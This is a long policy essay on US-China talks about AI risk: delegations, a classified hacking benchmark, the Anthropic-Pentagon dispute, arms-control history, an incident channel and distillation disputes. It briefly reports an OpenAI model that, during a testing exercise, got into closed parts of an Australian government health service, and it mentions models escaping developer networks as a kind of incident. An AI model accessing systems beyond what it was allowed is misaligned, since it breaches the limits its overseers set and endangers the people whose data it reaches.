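Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. National Security Council official Tarun Chhabra and State Department envoy Seth Center led the delegation. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

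Neither list includes a defence ministry, armed service or intelligence agency. The delegations could discuss military AI in general terms, but nobody named on either side ran the systems that a military limit would cover.

The two delegations also came to discuss different things. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Public accounts support Singer's description of the Chinese side. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Washington complained about China's misuse of AI and Beijing complained about American "restrictions and pressure".

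Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, pointed out that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although its arms-control department normally handles negotiations on global AI rules. Beijing seemed to be treating the meeting as more about relations with Washington than about AI safety.

The Asia Society disagrees with Singer about the Americans. It says the Geneva channel was the work of generalist diplomats and security council staff, without the institutions that could test frontier models. The official list is consistent with both accounts. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, and Commerce housed the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. But the White House did not name the institute, and experts on technology policy cannot necessarily judge what a model can do.

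RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the talks as a meeting of mid-level officials that was not aimed at substantive results. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China took part in such discussions partly to gain insight and influence, and partly to look like a responsible power. A delegation can achieve those aims without the authority to agree to anything.

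The most concrete result of that period came six months later from the leaders themselves, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, which ended only when Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026.

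The Asia Society says the channel ended with the change of American president mainly because the wrong institutions had staffed it. That is plausible, but one failure cannot prove it, since Trump's officials might have dropped a Biden initiative whoever had attended. CAISI, which did have technical staff, survived the transition under a new name but later lost a director to White House politics. Technical experts would have had more to discuss in a second round, but they might not have saved the channel.

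### What a secret test does to later talks

In 2026 the US government tried to bring some of its agencies together. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave them 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

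Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, and Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

The bargaining over the order was hard. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, but it doesn't name CAISI or include Commerce among the departments listed for the decision on which models are covered.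 It therefore gives the key decision to an agency with security powers and guarantees no part in it to CAISI, which has the government's most experienced testers.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a published threshold could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking and defending computer networks. But suppose Beijing later offers to warn Washington whenever a Chinese model becomes dangerously good at hacking. The two governments would have to agree on what "dangerously good" means, and American diplomats could not propose the NSA's threshold without declassifying it. Chinese officials also could not tell whether the Americans applied the same standard to OpenAI as to Moonshot.

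Negotiators could write a separate, open test for the agreement, but it might diverge from the secret one, so that a model passed the public test while the NSA privately considered it dangerous. Alternatively, each side could run its own secret test and report only whether a model had failed, but this would require the trust that the talks were supposed to build.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, grades risks and covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. This gives negotiators a shared vocabulary, but they would still need to agree on which tests to use and what scores should trigger action.

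The governments may find it easier to agree on tests for risks other than hacking. Singer suggests that they first discuss how to test for extreme risks, while withholding any specialist biological knowledge and the methods they use to make models disclose sensitive data. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be more promising subjects than cyber operations. Neither government wants nuclear or biological weapons to spread, while American complaints about Chinese hacking and the copying of American models make cyber operations a sensitive subject.

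### When a government distrusts its own developers

A government that wants to enforce limits on AI depends on developers to provide models for testing and to report honestly what they find. In the United States, the largest breach in that relationship was between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two,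 on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do either safely, while the Pentagon argued that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel its help as a company essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

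The courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing, and that the risk label was "arbitrary and capricious". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was relying on the claim that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

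On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the court considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

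The parties in the California case did not dispute that Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in its contracts, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used its models. If a treaty limited military uses of AI, a developer's assurance would therefore be no evidence that its government was complying.

The second clash came on 12 June, when a different department, Commerce, used export rules to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump's order had disclaimed compulsory licensing ten days earlier. The export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the ban covered all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, so the company had to turn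 both models off for everyone.

The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the withdrawal followed an evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

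Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and relations between them became calmer, perhaps in return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce. OpenAI was also under pressure. DW reported that it had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

If Anthropic's account is right, officials with the power to stop a model acted on thin technical evidence, which is an example of the expertise-authority gap. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the account is right. The episode also showed that Washington can take a closed model offline within hours, which a treaty partner might find reassuring. But that partner would also have seen the administration rule out compulsory licensing and then impose it on one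 company within ten days.

### Secrets and bargains inside the SALT delegations

Divided governments have reached agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from 1969 to 1972. According to John Newhouse's 1973 history *Cold Dawn*, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss what they knew of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. He said such information was a matter for the military.

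The story comes from the American side, but it fits how the talks worked. The negotiators used American figures for Soviet forces and American names for Soviet missiles. Moscow did not supply official numbers until the next round, later in the 1970s.

Secrecy of this kind did not prevent a deal, because American satellites could count Soviet missile silos regardless of what Soviet diplomats knew. Satellites cannot measure what an AI model can do, so a Chinese diplomat whose army kept him uninformed could not learn the missing facts from the Americans.

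The American military bargained more openly. When the agreements went to Congress in June 1972, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tied the chiefs' support to three assurances: better intelligence, modernised forces and vigorous weapons research. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also pressed Congress to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The chiefs had set similar conditions in 1963 for backing the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, including a continued programme of underground tests.

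Concessions that win military support help a treaty pass, but they can move the competition elsewhere. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement froze the number of missile launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. In an AI agreement, generals might ask for an exemption for military models or a guaranteed supply of chips. If both governments agreed to such exemptions, a cap on commercial training could leave the most secret projects unrestricted.

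### Signs that a delegation cannot commit its government

Outsiders rarely see a delegation's instructions, but they can look for several warning signs:

- Nobody in the delegation comes from the body that controls the subject. The published lists for Geneva had this problem with military AI.
- The two capitals announce different things. Beijing presented the new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit. By June, Washington had issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society, although Bessent had praised the planned talks.
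- Negotiators cannot discuss their own side's figures, or they depend on the other side's, as the Soviet civilians did.
- Another agency contradicts the official policy and nobody corrects it.
- The military ignores arrangements that diplomats value. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023 the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line meant for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

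These signs can mislead, because intelligence officers may advise a delegation without appearing on its list, and leaders can settle matters outside the formal negotiations. During the SALT talks, Henry Kissinger made some of the main trade-offs privately with the Soviet ambassador. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, complained in his memoir *Doubletalk* that he had not been kept informed.

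A more telling sign is whether the agencies that did not attend a meeting later receive orders and money to do what their country's delegation promised. For example, if American diplomats offered to share a threshold for dangerous hacking skills, the offer would mean little until the NSA agreed to declassify one.

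## Starting with channels and small agreements

A government whose agencies still disagree about limits on AI can promise to warn a rival about an accident, because a warning requires them to give up little. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which include hotlines, notice of missile tests and invitations to watch military exercises. These measures make each side less likely to misread what the other is doing, but they don't limit anyone's weapons. They also don't show that a rival is holding back, so they remove only part of the doubt that makes governments race.

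### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The best-known example came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his answer because that was faster.

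The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It was a teletype line rather than a telephone, so each leader had a written text and time to think. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators worked around the clock and sent hourly test messages. In the memorandum, each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

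In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said they had mistaken for an Egyptian one. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

Leaders can still send false messages over a working hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false.

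The 1963 memorandum put no limit on missiles, warheads or tests. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Neither side had to report anything until 1971, when the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems.

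### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States reached their first understanding on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. In June 2026, the Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

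The Lima statement was easy for both governments to accept because neither was proposing to let a machine launch its missiles. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision, such as software that interprets radar signals and alerts a president that an attack has begun. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. It wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept, and retired officers and scholars to continue the discussion unofficially.

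In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). In July, Quartz cited an unnamed source as saying that China would spend the next month deciding which ministry officials to send. The talks took about four months to begin.

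The first session eventually took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, had expected modest results. He told Reuters that the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

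A few days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published their own accounts of the results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's passage on AI beside the matching text from China's State Council, the country's cabinet.

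| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

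The texts are so similar that officials probably drafted them together, which is an improvement on the one-sided announcement in May. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but China's own text still uses "AI". Neither passage defines an incident or a frontier model, or commits anyone to limit anything.

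AI was seventh on the Chinese list of eight results. After the list, the ministry said that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because officers would probably hear about an accident with a military system before the Treasury did.

The latest understanding is the hardest to assess. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

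The broader promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved but not in control.

China's official account does not mention the military understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm an agreement about armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.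 The understanding deserves less weight than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

### What the incident channel still needs

The September channel is the most practical of these agreements. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has since described a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) set out what was still unknown on 17 November. The table compares the channel with the hotline.

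| | Hotline of 1963 | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message | An emergency, as either leader judges it | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| Who answers | Operators on duty day and night | Not public |
| How fast | Prompt delivery to the head of government | Bessent promises speed, but no deadline is public |
| What follows | Nothing required | Not public |

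The hotline also began without a definition of an emergency. Leaders in 1963 did not need one to recognise a nuclear crisis, but an AI incident may look like ordinary hacking. In June 2026, during an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have taken the intrusion for American espionage.

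Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of mistake in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he says the two countries have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or how the side that receives one should react.

The 2024 definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, covers many kinds of harm, including violations of rights and damage to property. That makes it much too broad for a crisis line. The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 is a better model because it named specific events. An AI version could require notice when a model escapes from its developer's network, when it attacks a foreign computer system without instructions, or when someone steals the weights of a frontier model. Governments would find the theft hardest to admit.

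Bessent's phrase about each country's own models raises another difficulty. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital. The Chinese government may know nothing about the attack. If Beijing has no duty to respond, the channel will miss many of the most likely incidents. If Beijing does have a duty, it will have to answer for people it can't control.

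How quickly governments can warn each other of an AI accident depends partly on companies. The armed forces that own a nuclear weapon are the first to know about an accident with it, but an AI developer will often know about an accident before its government does. The company's lawyers may want several days to work out what happened before they tell anyone. During that time, a hotline between capitals would do little good unless each government also had a fast line to its own developers.

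The two governments also need to agree on what each side must do after a warning. The sender might have to provide technical records within a day, for example, and the receiver might have to delay any retaliation until it had studied them. Intelligence agencies would probably object, because records of an intrusion can reveal how they detected it. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

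Rehearsals would be an easy way to find these problems. A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China recommends that the two countries run scenario exercises on AI risks, together or in parallel. An exercise would show within hours whether anyone answers and whether that person is allowed to say anything useful.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Xinhua's account of their meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session for officials. Because the September texts committed them only to an "exchange", both governments could say that the presidents' conversation counted, though it is unlikely to have settled practical details such as who staffs a channel overnight.

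Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December and lists support for "super intelligence" among the summit's themes. The presidents could agree a joint text on the channel, but they also have tariff cuts to finalise and a trade truce to extend.

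The other G20 members are unlikely to add much. According to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the American hosts had cut back the formal agenda by July, leaving the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents. Stan also reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Cooperating while competing

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent made the administration's fullest case for the talks. He argued that the two countries could compete for supremacy in AI and still guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.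 He told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

After Shenzhen, he said that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead, because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A hotline is consistent with both claims, because it doesn't reduce either country's lead. Testing before release is harder to reconcile with them, because a test that delays a launch gives a competitor time to catch up.

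Trump has been less enthusiastic. On the day of his September talks with Xi, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). At that summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He sounded a little more open after Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. But he said he and Xi had not discussed what these would be, and he still opposed strong regulation.

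Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chinese negotiators may reasonably conclude that Washington wants the channel and little more.

Before the September summit, Trump called fears that AI could end humanity a conspiracy to help China in the race, ChinaTechNews.com reports, while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of spreading the same fears to help America. A proposal to slow down probably can't work amid such suspicion, but a warning channel can, because each side wants to hear about an accident whatever it thinks of the other's motives.

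### Attempts to include more countries

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could give governments a common account of the risks, but it has no power over any developer.

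Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it partly as a way for poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. American officials who reject global governance in general are unlikely to accept a body based in China.

Britain is offering a set of principles instead of an organisation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The section on incidents could be the most useful, because a definition of an incident that twenty governments had discussed would give the United States and China a starting point for their own. Britain will still need the support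 of the American government, which has just asked the G20 to leave AI alone.

### Whether small steps lead to limits

Supporters of small steps point out that the alternative is usually nothing. The scholar who recommended exercises calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where their interests overlap, according to AI Safety in China. Xiao (2026) similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreements as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

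European arms control is the best evidence for this view. Thirty-five states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to give three weeks' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they agreed in Stockholm to give six weeks' notice of smaller exercises and to accept inspections they could not refuse. In 1990 NATO and the Soviet bloc signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe. Each step gave officers practice at something the next one required. But this practice probably mattered less than Mikhail Gorbachev's desire, after he came to power in 1985, to reduce the burden of the arms race.

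The sceptics' best example is the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which followed the hotline agreement by about six weeks. By protecting people from radioactive fallout, it removed the main reason the public objected to testing. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, all the later ones underground, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996. An AI channel could have the same effect if it let both presidents tell worried voters they had dealt with the problem.

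These cases differ partly in what each step gave the next to build on. The Stockholm agreement turned a loose promise into a duty that inspectors could check. The understandings on AI have so far become looser. Both governments published the first, a narrow sentence about nuclear weapons, but a single American official described the later, broader one about military decisions, in two versions. A published definition of an incident, or a joint exercise, would be better evidence of progress than another summit.

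Small steps also take time. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. If developers fully automate AI research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect, the United States and China will have to negotiate limits while they are still working out how to communicate in a crisis.

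## Keeping disputes over copying, spying and chips from ending the talks

In the summer of 2026, American and Chinese officials were arranging a new AI dialogue while their governments accused each other of copying AI models. The dispute began over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and soon spread to chips. Disputes like this can lead a government to cancel a meeting in protest. Even if officials keep meeting, each side can grow more certain that the other only wants to win.

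### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, often one run by another company, keeps the best answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

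The student model does not learn everything the teacher model can do, and its developer still needs advanced chips. But a company short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times.

Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, treats permission as the key distinction. It objects to companies that use deception or bypass access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities.

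Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the US Senate that Anthropic had barred customers in China and, since September 2025, majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Chhabra led the American delegation in Geneva and now runs national security policy at Anthropic. As a result of these restrictions, a Chinese safety institute can't simply buy access to Claude to test it, although shared testing would require similar access.

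Sellers struggle to tell distillation from ordinary use. A software company that asks Claude to fix thousands of bugs sends much the same requests as a company collecting training data, and they differ in how they later use the answers on their own computers. Anthropic therefore relies on signs such as false accounts and unusual volumes of traffic. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

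Proving copying would require examining the student model's training data, which developers guard closely. Even a student model calling itself Claude is weak evidence, because it could have learned the name from the many Claude answers on the public web.

Blocking accounts doesn't stop distillation for long. Many Chinese users reach American models through "transfer stations", services that pass on their customers' requests and hide where they came from. SCSP cautions that customers of these services aren't necessarily distilling anything. Some probably just want to use the model.

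### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in mid-July 2026. It topped a public ranking of models for programming web pages, ahead of every closed model, and rumours soon spread that Moonshot had made it by distillation. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied this on 21 July and credited K3's performance to an original architecture.

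The next day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, as Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US government bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of them in Thailand.

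Within hours, Bessent threatened Moonshot with financial sanctions and a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing would severely restrict the company's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* (2026).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had first launched Fable before the Commerce Department's ban, which lasted from 12 June to 30 June. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers after most of the training is done.

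The timing does count against the stronger claim that Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several outside experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. 李 reports that Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, attacked K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. His opinion carries some weight because he works for a competitor and had no reason to flatter Moonshot.

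Anthropic published its figure of 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges in February, so those exchanges are at most evidence that Moonshot had used earlier Claude models. Moonshot may well have trained on some of Claude's answers, but the public evidence suggests that most of K3's strength came from Moonshot's own engineering.

On 27 July China's commerce ministry responded that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry called the American charges baseless and an example of "artificial intelligence hegemonism", and said China would take all necessary measures if the United States harmed its interests.

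*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, called the accusation a familiar routine in which Washington poses as a victim of theft before imposing sanctions. Bessent's threat, made so soon after Kratsios's post, fitted this description.

Officials were more restrained in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American commerce officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against real theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

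The public dispute continued in September, when US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers had told the government about a method that is harder to stop, in which a competitor buys records of other people's conversations with a model. The buyer never contacts the model's owner, so the owner has no account to block. Beijing again warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

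### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

On 17 November, Reuters published the broadest public evidence, a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies had written software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material. Alibaba's researchers described using two OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used one to generate plans for coordinating AI agents.

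*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train specialised ones small enough to run on local computers. This helps explain why American officials treat distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

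The November review shows that the practice is common, but it can't show how much Chinese developers gained from it. The named examples involve older OpenAI models and fairly small training sets, and none concerns Fable or Kimi K3. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Researchers who name their teacher model in a published paper aren't hiding the copying as a thief would, although they may still have broken the terms set by the model's owner.

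The main disagreement is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP acknowledges that test scores cannot settle the question, because a model that gained its skills through distillation can score the same as one that learned them independently.

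How much Chinese developers depend on distilling American models affects how risky it would be for the United States to slow down. If they depend on it heavily, an American pause would leave them with nothing new to copy, and they would find it hard to move ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. If Chinese progress comes mostly from Chinese engineering, it is more dangerous for the United States to pause alone, but punishing distillation would also do less to preserve the American lead. Officials who blame distillation for most of China's catching up therefore have less reason than others to fear a pause.

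### What the chip rules allow

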